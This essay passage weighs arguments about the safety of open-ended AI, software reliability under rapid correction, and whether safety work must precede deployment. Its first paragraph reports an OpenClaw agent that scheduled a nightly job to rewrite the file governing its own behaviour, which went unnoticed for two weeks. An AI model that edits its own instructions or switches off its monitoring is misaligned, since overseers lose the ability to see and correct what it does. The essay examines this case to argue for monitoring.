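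Changes can also go unnoticed when nothing visibly fails. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly task to add new instructions to the file that governed its behaviour. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Monitoring would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as its results, and the agent could not be allowed to switch the monitoring off.

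Rapid correction doesn't guarantee steady improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a correction is as likely to make them less reliable as more reliable. Each correction also produces a new version that has had little testing. Rapid correction suits a film recommendation service much better than an aircraft, because a bad recommendation does little harm and viewers will soon complain.

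### Whether safety work must come first

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers must address the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it widely. They describe a tradeoff in which developers can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. Their main example is OpenClaw. Within 60 days of launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry that distributes the skills.

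The example shows that growth can outpace security work, but not that the tradeoff is unavoidable. They call it structural without proving it, and a faster checker could let developers release more new artifacts without lowering their standards. The tradeoff is more convincing as a description of what developers face with current tools.

In reply to critics, they also say that they don't want to constrain development broadly, although elsewhere they say that researchers must address the risks "before further development". They accept freer exploration in art and games, and ask for more caution in areas such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Because they argue that no single test is enough for a system that keeps changing, they can't mean that developers should finish testing before deployment. The most sensible reading is that they want the monitors, limits and means of stopping the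 system to be in place before people depend on it.

The case for waiting is strong when failures are irreversible, but waiting can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. In their 2011 article, they add that society could accept a less strict target early in a system's life, if people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't pretend the evidence meets the stricter target.
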